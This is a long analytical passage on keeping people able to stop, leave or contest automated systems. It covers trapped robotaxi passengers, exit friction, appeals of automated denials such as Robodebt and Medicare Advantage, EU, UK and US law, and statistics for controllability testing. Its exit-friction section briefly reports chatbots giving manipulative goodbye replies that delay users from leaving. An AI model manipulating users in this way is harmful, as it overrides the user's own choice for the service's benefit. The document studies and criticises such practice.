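A driver can take over from a car's software, but a robotaxi passenger has to get the car to stop and then get out. Waymo's robotaxis, which operate in several US cities, have a "pull over" button. International Business Times' *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes a case in which passengers said a Waymo had trapped them in the middle of a street. The company replied that the passengers had pressed the button, that the car had stopped beside a sidewalk and that they could have got out at any time. Even if Waymo is right, passengers who think they can't open the door will stay inside, so the car should tell them when it is safe to leave and how to open the door.

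A service can also fail to stop when a user needs it to. Fortune (2025) describes a Waymo that kept circling a parking lot while taking a passenger, Mike Johns, to the airport. A support agent speaking through the car's speakers suggested that the car had a routing problem, but could do little to stop it. A passenger's stop control shouldn't depend on the software that plans the route, for the same reason that an AI agent's stop control should be outside the model.

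On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan. A passenger in one car read on its screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, AP reports. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually opened the door and left. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in a middle lane, according to WTOP.

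When Baidu robotaxis froze mid-ride in Wuhan, one passenger had to call more than a dozen times over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he turned to the police, who found a driver to move the car to a spot where he could get out (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026). Another passenger reported spending over 90 minutes on an overpass surrounded by trucks, during which the company canceled the order (post quoted in Information Age, *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic*). Police reported no injuries.

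The doors worked in at least some of these cars, but passengers had nowhere safe to go. They needed people to come and help them leave, and a support line that can handle one stranded car will be overwhelmed by a hundred. An operator should plan for all its cars in a city stopping at once, and should alert the police itself instead of leaving this to passengers.

The phone network can fail at the same time as the cars. In December 2025 a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and cellular service, and many Waymos stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that the cars are trained to call for remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light. The instructions for leaving the car and the software that responds to the stop button should therefore be stored in the car.

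Car doors also need to open without power. In many newer cars, the ordinary handle operates an electric latch, with a separate mechanical release as a backup. China's mandatory standard GB 48001-2026 requires a mechanical release on the inside and outside of car doors from January 2027, with two more years for models already approved. It also requires signs inside the car showing how to open the door. These signs matter more in a robotaxi than in a private car, because a passenger may never have sat in that model before.

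A mechanical release can still fail the fifth check. In September 2025 the US regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla Model Y doors that would not open from the outside, after parents reported that they couldn't get back in to their children. The cars have manual releases inside, but NHTSA noted that a child may be unable to reach or operate them. Adults can also be temporarily unable to use a release, for example when they are asleep. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Rescuers therefore need a way to open the door from outside that doesn't depend on the passenger or on the operator answering the phone.

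### When friction is justified

Companies have legitimate reasons to slow down or block some exits. People press "cancel" by accident, a child may be using the phone, and deleting an account can destroy years of messages. Leaving can also be physically dangerous, so a taxi door shouldn't open at 60 kilometers per hour, even if the passenger presses the button to open it.

Asking people to confirm once before they leave delays them only briefly. Everyone in the goodbye experiment had to confirm, and people who received a plain goodbye still left after 16 seconds on average. The manipulative replies caused the longer delays and did not protect anyone from a mistake. Preventing accidents also cannot justify a feed that switches back by itself, because this undoes a choice the user made on purpose.

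Other friction is harder to defend on these grounds. De Freitas and colleagues mention services that let people delete an account only from a desktop browser. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that canceling Amazon Prime took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The case also covered people who had signed up without meaning to. If the extra screens were meant to prevent accidental clicks, Amazon would presumably have added them to the sign-up process too.

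As with other reversible mistakes, letting users undo an accidental cancellation usually works better than adding steps to prevent it. The company can close the account at once, stop charging for it, and keep the data for 30 days so the user can restore the account. It can also learn how common accidents are by counting the users who restore their accounts within a day or so. If 2 in 100 do, extra screens would have needlessly slowed down the other 98, and the 2 already have their accounts back.

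## Designing opt-outs and appeals for automated decisions

People who dislike a chatbot can delete it, but few people choose the systems that help decide whether they get a loan, an operation or a benefit, or whether they pass an airport checkpoint. These applicants, patients, claimants and travelers can leave only by giving up what they came for. To avoid harm they depend on four things, which they usually meet in this order:

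1. Notice that a system is involved and what it has decided.
2. An opt-out, or a human alternative to the automated decision.
3. A challenge that a human reviews.
4. Suspension of the decision's effect until the review ends.

People appealing an automated decision may have weeks instead of seconds, but they still have to act before the harm occurs. A patient wrongly refused an operation has to notice the refusal, understand it, gather evidence and wait for a reviewer before it is too late to operate. A patient who wins the appeal a month after that point may get money back, but has still suffered the harm.

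### Giving notice while the decision can still change

A useful notice states that an automated system was involved, what the decision is, and when it takes effect. It also gives the data and main reasons behind the decision, the steps for objecting, and the deadline. A sentence in a privacy policy about possible "automated processing" provides none of this information.

When people are notified matters as much as what they are told. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report must first send the applicant a copy. An applicant whose report contains another person's conviction can point out the error before the job goes to someone else. A US lender must also give reasons for refusing credit, but it can do so after the refusal, when a mortgage applicant may already have lost the house to another buyer.

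In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice set out what an explanation of an automated decision has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough.

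This kind of explanation is practical because it shows the person what to check. An applicant who learns that the loan would have been approved without a missed payment in March can look for proof that the payment arrived. But the ruling came nearly three years after an Austrian court referred the case, long after the customer needed another phone contract. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. This protects both sides but can easily use up the time the person has to avoid harm.

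### Offering a human alternative

An opt-out has to be offered before the decision is made, and it has to lead to a real alternative. If a loan applicant opts out and a bank employee just follows the same credit score, the automated system still determines the outcome. And if a human decision takes six weeks when the automated one takes a minute, applicants who need the money within days can't choose the human one.

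An opt-out can be officially available but still hard to use, as at US airports. At many checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a camera to compare a traveler's face with the photo on their identity document. Travelers may decline and have an officer make the comparison instead, and the agency says they will not lose their place in line. This is a good alternative because it takes little time and happens at the same desk.

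Officers seem to tell few travelers that they can decline face recognition. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected reports from several hundred travelers for *Comply to Fly?* (2025), and about 99 percent said no officer had told them they could decline. The travelers volunteered their reports, and many probably already had doubts about face recognition, so they don't represent all passengers. But such travelers would be more likely than most to know their rights, and an officer's failure to mention the option matters more to people who don't already know about it.

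The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that signs about Customs and Border Protection's face recognition were sometimes missing, and that notices gave travelers little information about how to opt out. Customs and Border Protection had audited the privacy practices of only one of its more than 20 airline partners.

A traveler who first sees the opt-out sign at the camera has a few seconds to read it and speak up, with a line waiting behind them. Airlines could print the choice on the boarding pass, which would give travelers hours to decide. Officers could also ask "camera or manual check?" so that neither answer feels like a refusal.

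An opt-out may be available only to some people. Since December 2025, US border rules have allowed officers to require photographs from nearly all noncitizens entering or leaving the country, while citizens can still ask for a manual check. Two people in the same line can therefore face the same error when only one of them can opt out.

### Letting a human reverse the decision

A reviewer can prevent harm only if they have the authority to change the decision, access to the evidence behind it, and enough time to read what the affected person has sent. It also helps if the reviewer had no part in the original decision. If these conditions are not met, an organization can add human review without changing any outcomes.

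ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, since patients had already had the tests. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was little more than a symbolic act.

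The deadline for a review has to fit the harm. Suppose a patient needs a treatment within 14 days. The refusal takes 2 days to arrive, and the patient and doctor need 8 more to write an appeal. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, normally have 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient has not yet received. The total is 2 + 8 + 30 = 40 days, which is far too long. An expedited appeal takes at most 72 hours, so the total falls to 13 days and the patient gets the treatment with a day to spare. A notice that fails to mention the expedited route could therefore cost the patient the treatment. (The 2, 8 and 14 days are invented.)

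Medicare Advantage also provides some of the best figures on how many people challenge a refusal. Its plans require doctors to get approval in advance for some care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organization KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered.

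Appeals therefore overturned about 9 percent of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), or some 380,000, while about 3.6 million denials were never appealed. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 percent at CVS, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged across insurers from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 80.7 percent doesn't show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers have to publish the share of appeals that succeed but not how many people appeal, which is the most relevant number here.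 Without it, readers can't calculate from these figures what share of all denials were overturned on appeal.

The 80 percent reversal rate for appealed denials doesn't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some reversals happen because a doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request. In a sample of 2019 denials reviewed for the inspector general of the US health department, 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The insurers' figures also don't separate denials that involved AI from those that did not.

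### Illustrative example: 100 wrongful denials

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 100 people. Ten of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 8 of those denials. The reversal rate is 80 percent, but the appeals process has protected only 8 percent of those wrongly denied care.

people protected = wrongful denials × share appealed × share reversed × share reversed in time

The last factor matters because some reversals arrive after the harm. If half of the 8 come too late for the treatment to work, only 4 people avoid the harm. The table shows how different improvements would change the result. (All the numbers are invented.)

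| Change | Appeals | Reversals | Reversed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Reviewers catch every error | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Every reversal arrives in time | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Three times as many people appeal | 30 | 24 | 12 |

Perfectly accurate reviewers would protect only one more person, and faster review would protect four more. The largest gain would come from reaching the 90 people who never appealed. An insurer that reports only its 80 percent reversal rate leaves those 90 people out. The rate can also rise as the process gets worse, because a harder form may deter everyone except people with overwhelming evidence.

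### Suspending the decision during the review

If a decision takes something away from a person, the organization can wait until the review is finished before acting on it, so that a slow review does much less damage. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Someone without money for food can't wait for a hearing or easily prepare for one.

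Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, uses the same approach. If a patient asks for a hearing before a service is due to end, the state generally has to continue the service until the decision. The state may try to recover the cost if the patient loses, which can frighten people with good cases. Hospital patients on Medicare face less risk. If they appeal their discharge in time, they can stay during the review without paying for the extra days, apart from their usual share of costs.

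Suspending an automated decision during an appeal can also cause problems. An organization that keeps paying during every appeal will pay some people who are not entitled to the money, and releasing a blocked bank transfer during a review would defeat the purpose of blocking it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The Court weighed three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Designers can use the same factors to decide when an appeal should automatically suspend a decision.

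Suspending a refusal during an appeal does not help the applicant, because someone whose loan refusal is on hold still has no loan. The closest alternative is to preserve what the person would otherwise lose while waiting. For example, a landlord can hold the apartment for three days, a university can keep the place open, and an insurer can approve the first week of a treatment.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

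Averaging annual income across fortnights fails for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and received benefits while out of work for the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that early letters had left out the number of the dedicated helpline. If the person didn't reply, the system could use the averaged income to calculate a debt, and the government could add a 10 percent fee, send debt collectors or take the money from a tax refund. Deanna Amato found out about her debt when the government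 took her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address.

According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It repaid the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard evidence from families who linked the debts to suicides, which no payment could reverse.

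Some people appealed and won. In 2017, a member of the welfare appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the government did not challenge them in a higher court, so the government continued to use the method on everyone else. When one person's appeal succeeds, an appeals process should therefore have a way to correct the same error for everyone affected. If a reviewer finds a fault in the method, the organization should suspend every decision that relied on that method.

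Suspending collection until the person had replied or a human had confirmed the debt would have prevented much of the financial loss, even with the same faulty calculation. Amato would have kept her refund while someone found her address. The letters would still have frightened people, so the better protection was not to send claims based on averaging at all.

### The law in December 2026

The laws differ mainly in which of these protections they require. None of the general rules in the table suspends a decision as soon as someone challenges it.

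| Rule | Notice or explanation | Opt-out or human alternative | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Yes | Ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Yes, where the exception is a contract or consent |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, about the decision | Mostly no | Yes |
| California's automated decision rules | Yes, before use | Yes, with exceptions | Where the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out |
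| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation on request | No | No |
| US federal guidance to agencies (M-25-21) | No general duty to notify each person | No | Yes, "when appropriate" |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list them. People challenging a benefits decision authorized by law may therefore have weaker rights than people challenging a loan decision made under the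 contract or consent exception.

In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice closed a gap in these rights. Banks used scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to decide on loans. SCHUFA could say that the bank made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people don't object.

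In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EU governments have since backed away from part of the proposal. An April 2026 explanatory note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions.

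However, a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would still let an organization use the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by automated means. European regulators' guidelines currently treat automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the draft, a bank with enough loan officers to decide applications themselves could automate its refusals and offer human review afterward. The applicant would keep the right to appeal but lose much of the protection that applies before the decision.

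None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the proposed safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). Article 22 applies in its original form until the institutions agree.

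In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a 1.2-second approval should not exempt an organization from these duties. The new rules make automation easier to introduce but rely much more on people to appeal.

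California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must notify people before using the technology and offer an opt-out, but they need not offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the information that the person appealing provides. Some hiring, admission and work allocation decisions are also exempt from the opt-out requirement. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

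The exception for appeals treats an appeal as a substitute for an opt-out, but an appeal can only reverse a wrongful refusal that an opt-out could have prevented. An opt-out can also come too late, because a business has up to 15 business days to stop processing that has already begun, and a system can refuse a loan in a second. To be protected, people have to opt out as soon as they get the notice.

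Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives no right to opt out, to have a human reconsider the decision or to have it suspended, but the explanation can help the person challenge the decision under other laws.

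Article 86 depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk. The changes that postponed the Act's deadlines have been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People will therefore probably be unable to rely on Article 86 in practice until late 2027, when the rules for uses such as credit scoring are due to apply.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate," for uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also told agencies to offer an opt-out where practicable, but the new one doesn't. Agencies can waive the requirements in some cases.

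Medicare's rules allow an insurer to use an algorithm to help with a decision about care, but the insurer must consider the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or other qualified professional must also review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. That review helps even patients who would never appeal, provided the reviewer spends enough time on it.

### Who has to act

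To opt out of an automated decision or appeal it, the person at risk has to read the notice, find the form, collect documents and meet a deadline, often while ill or short of money. *Administrative Burden*, a 2018 book by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, describes how such burdens fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. A safeguard may therefore do nothing for someone who can't read the notice, even if it works for a confident applicant with a lawyer.

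The objection is strong. If nearly nine in ten of the Medicare denials go unchallenged, the right to appeal cannot be the main protection against wrongful ones. But the problem is that the affected person has to start the process, and designers can change that. They can make a human decision the default for the most serious outcomes and let people choose the automated route if they prefer speed. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, whether or not the worker knows about the rule. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

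Organizations can also start a review themselves. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to check more carefully at the first stage, according to KFF. That could help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in federal marketplace plans, where no such automatic review exists. The programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The automatic review also happens only after a first appeal, which most patients never make.

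Reviewing every denial would also cover those patients. Suppose the 100 wrongful denials in the example are among 800 denials, and reviewers catch only 40 percent of the errors without hearing from the patients. They would still correct 40 wrongful denials instead of 8. This would take 800 ÷ 40 = 20 reviews for each person helped. If a review takes half an hour, that is ten hours of work per person, which is clearly worthwhile for cancer treatment but not for a parking permit.

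Automatic review is practical on a large scale. The US Social Security Administration must review at least half of the disability claims that state agencies approve, before payments begin. Congress designed that check to catch people who should not receive benefits. An agency that can afford it could apply a similar check to refusals.

People still need opt-outs and appeals when there are defaults, because they often know something that isn't in the file, such as that a missed payment was actually a brother's with the same name. A good automatic review would therefore include one or two specific questions for the person instead of waiting for a complete appeal.

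### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

All these protections assume that a human will notice what the system got wrong. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often add their own biases. The promise of oversight also makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who approved the result.

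Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, then submit both to public review before the system goes live. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human. His proposal reverses the usual burden of proof, under which an agency can adopt a system by promising that somebody will check it.

Later evidence supports much of his case. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. This suggests that banks should be wary of relying on loan officers to correct biased scores.

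*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, some with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's, but in one experiment they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic minorities. Officials may therefore avoid over-relying on algorithms in general and still let through errors that hurt a particular group.

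Most of this research concerns people who see a recommendation before anyone has complained about it. Appeal reviewers have an advantage over them, because the person appealing has pointed to a possible error and may have sent new evidence. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage show that reviewers do change decisions under these conditions. But among the six large insurers in the 2025 figures, the share of successful appeals ranged from 40 percent at Kaiser to over 90 percent at Centene. The gap could come from differences in the quality of initial decisions, in patients or in reviewers' instructions, and the rates alone can't show which.

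Designers can preserve the advantages of an appeal by giving reviewers the person's evidence first and revealing the system's score only after the reviewers have written down a provisional view. This takes longer than showing them a score and an "uphold" button, so an organization with many appeals will be tempted to skip it. It should at least do this for decisions that cause people to lose their home, income or medical care. If it can't, Green's argument suggests that it should not automate those decisions.

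## Testing with people and tracking use after release

Reviewers can miss errors and drivers can brake too late, so a team that relies on people to avoid harm has to test whether they can. Before release, the team can expose people to a safe version of the hazard and count how many avoid the harm. After release, it has to keep checking, because the product, its users and their habits all change.

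### Running the test

A controllability test has five steps:

1. State the harm to be avoided.
2. Set a pass criterion.
3. Recruit people like those at risk.
4. Make the event a surprise.
5. Count who avoids the harm in time.

fka's *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022) describes a test that followed these steps. fka is an engineering company in Aachen, Germany, and carmakers and their suppliers paid for the work. In a steer-by-wire car, no shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so an electronic fault can turn the wheels or change how the steering feels. Experts had set the faults in 12 combinations of car and fault to a strength they considered C0, "controllable in general." fka checked their judgment with ordinary drivers on a test track.

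The harm to avoid was leaving the lane, and a driver failed if a tire touched one of the cones that marked it. In one test, the car was going 80 kilometers per hour in a lane 2.75 meters wide when a fault steered the front wheels back and forth for 2.1 seconds. Touching a cone is much less serious than crashing, but it lets a team count failures without hurting anyone. A driver who was already close to the edge of the lane is more likely to fail. fka accepted this because someone who drives off-center on a test track probably does so on the road too.

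A recruitment firm found a balanced mix of men and women aged 20 to 65 who drove at least 2,500 kilometers a year. fka invited 28 people for each of its six cars to get at least 20 valid results per fault, but bad weather and technical problems left one combination of car and fault with 15. Longer studies need more spare participants. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, which brought people back for five sessions, lost 8 of the 30 participants in its first study to missed appointments and technical problems.

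fka also excluded drivers who touched cones unusually often when there was no fault. This helps isolate the effect of the fault, but bad drivers use the roads too, and they may be the people least able to cope. A team that wants to know what share of the public will avoid the harm should report its results both with and without such exclusions.

To keep the faults a surprise, fka told the drivers that it was recording human driving styles for automated cars. They drove two practice laps and then six more, with one fault in the third lap and another in the sixth. fka advises against more than two faults per person, because people start to expect them.

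No driver left the lane in nine of the 12 combinations. One driver did in each of two others, and the remaining combination was the one with too few results. fka also asked drivers to rate how serious each fault felt from 0 to 10. They rated it dangerous in 10 of 279 valid runs, but the car stayed in its lane in all ten. One of the two drivers who left the lane rated the fault 2, or barely noticeable. People's impressions can help a team improve a product, but they are a poor substitute for counting who avoided the harm.

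The same steps work for software. To find out whether users of the payment assistant would cancel a wrong payment within the 30 minutes the bank allows, a team could give people test money and tell them the study is about invoice layouts. Sometime in the second week, the assistant would pay the wrong supplier. The team should explain the deception afterward. Participants should include people who use screen readers and people who rarely bank online.

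### The 20-participant rule

Carmakers often test 20 people per fault, the same number given in the ISO 26262-3 guidance. The practice comes from RESPONSE, a series of European research projects that began in 1998. Before RESPONSE, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, manufacturers had no clear targets for how drivers should interact with assistance systems. The projects led to the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), published in 2009 by ACEA, the European carmakers' association.

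Under the rule, a design passes only if all 20 people avoid the harm. Suppose that only 85 percent of drivers can avoid it. The chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all succeed is then

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percent.

If the true share were below 85 percent, 20 successes out of 20 would be even less likely. A team that sees this result can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 85 percent of drivers can avoid the harm. The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If a design falls short of 85 percent, the test will wrongly pass it less than one time in 20.

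The calculation works for any target share p. The team needs enough people, n, for the chance of a lucky clean result to be 5 percent or less:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For 90 percent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, so the team needs 29 people. The last column of the table allows for one failure, which takes a longer calculation.

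| Share the team wants to support | People needed if nobody fails | People needed if one person fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Nineteen people would be enough to support 85 percent, and 20 successes support about 86 percent. But carmakers commonly use the rule to justify a C2 rating, which requires at least 90 percent in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. An assessor who applies that threshold should ask for 29 people.

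One failure makes a large difference in such a small group. If the true share is p, the chance of at most one failure among 20 people is

p²⁰ + 20 × (1 − p) × p¹⁹

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.78. A test in which 19 of 20 people (95 percent) succeed therefore only supports claiming a success rate of at least about 78 percent.

A strict pass mark can also lead to different outcomes for equally strong evidence. In one SUV that fka tested, 1 of 24 drivers left the lane, so fka rejected the experts' rating. In a compact car, none of 15 did, and fka gave no verdict. Both results support the claim that at least about 82 percent of drivers would stay in the lane.

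The nine combinations that passed do not establish C0 either, since C0 means that practically everyone can avoid the harm. Each had 20 to 28 successes, which support only the claim that at least 86 to 90 percent of drivers can avoid it. Pooling all 279 valid runs, including the two failures, would raise that figure to about 98 percent, but the pool mixes six cars and several kinds of fault, and most drivers appear in it twice. The pooled figure could easily hide one fault that many drivers can't handle.

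### Retesting and expert judgment

Good designs will often fail the 20-participant rule. If 95 percent of people can avoid the harm, all 20 participants will succeed only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A team whose decent product fails will be tempted to explain the result away or test again.

Repeating a test on an unchanged design weakens the evidence. A design that only 85 percent of people can control has a 3.9 percent chance of passing one test, but an 18 percent chance of passing at least one of five. Adding people after a failure causes a similar problem. If a team plans for 20, sees one failure and recruits ten more to reach the 30 in the table, its risk of wrongly passing the same design rises from 3.9 to 6.6 percent. The team should choose how many people to test and how many failures to permit before the test, and report every test it runs.

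Most companies won't recruit 299 people for each fault, so they often rely on experts to justify a C1 rating. ACEA's code allows an expert panel or a direct recommendation by the development team instead of a test with ordinary drivers.

Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, tested whether experts give more precise judgments, using agreement within each group as the measure of precision. In a BMW driving simulator, 19 employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of assistance systems went through eight critical situations and rated how disturbing each one was. The experts agreed with one another measurably more closely than the other group did in only one of the eight situations. When a situation was repeated, both groups' ratings changed by similar amounts.

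The experts' median rating was more severe in all eight situations, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. This caution makes experts useful for rejecting bad designs before anyone pays for a test track, but it doesn't help them tell 95 percent from 99 percent, as a C1 rating requires.

### What a test can miss

People in a simulator know that a crash won't hurt them, and a simulator that doesn't move can't reproduce the jolt that makes a driver correct the steering by reflex. A simulator may correctly rank two warning designs and still give the wrong success rate for both. Test tracks feel more real, but they limit what a team can safely try. fka limited its tests to 80 kilometers per hour and warns against extending its results to higher speeds, because a car's response to steering changes with speed. UNECE Regulation 171 has separate annexes for physical tests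 and for judging the credibility of virtual ones.

Volunteers are rarely a random sample of the people at risk. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, and acknowledges that the group's uniformity limits how far the results apply. The first study in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* had 18 men and 4 women, with an average age of about 26. Testing more people from the same group doesn't solve this problem, because 299 successful students provide no evidence about drivers in their seventies.

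People who expect something to happen react faster. fka's cover story reduced this effect, but fka concedes that anyone driving on a test track stays unusually alert. Short tests also leave out the months of trouble-free use that come before most real failures. The driver adaptation studies partly address this by making the system fail at the end of five sessions. More teams could copy this design.

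Most of these gaps make people look more capable in tests than they will be in daily use. Some make people look less capable, as when a driver fails because the test car is wider than their own. On balance, a team should worry more about undeserved passes than undeserved failures.

Bystanders are the hardest group to test. fka's study included only drivers, and researchers should not put volunteers in front of a swerving car. A team can instead show pedestrians the same event in virtual reality, or measure from video when the car's change of direction becomes visible. For a loan decision, the team can send people a realistic refusal letter and count how many find the error and the appeal form before the deadline.

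### Measures for AI products

Outside the car industry, no common rule says how many people to test. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), known as TS 25058, explains how to evaluate the properties in ISO/IEC 25059, including user controllability. The evaluator needs a running system, test items designed for its controls, and tools that can send instructions, observe the system's response and measure delays. The evaluator then tests every required control, along with useful combinations of them, and can check four things:

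- **Correctness:** the system carries out a correct instruction and stays in its current state after an incorrect one.
- **Duration:** how long the control takes, including steps such as handing control over.
- **Reliability:** whether the control still works during faults and unexpected events, which evaluators can test by causing faults on purpose.
- **Number of operations:** how many actions the controller has to take.

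The reliability check is particularly valuable because people most need a stop button when something else has already failed. An evaluator could block the payment assistant's network connection or fill its queue, then send the stop command.

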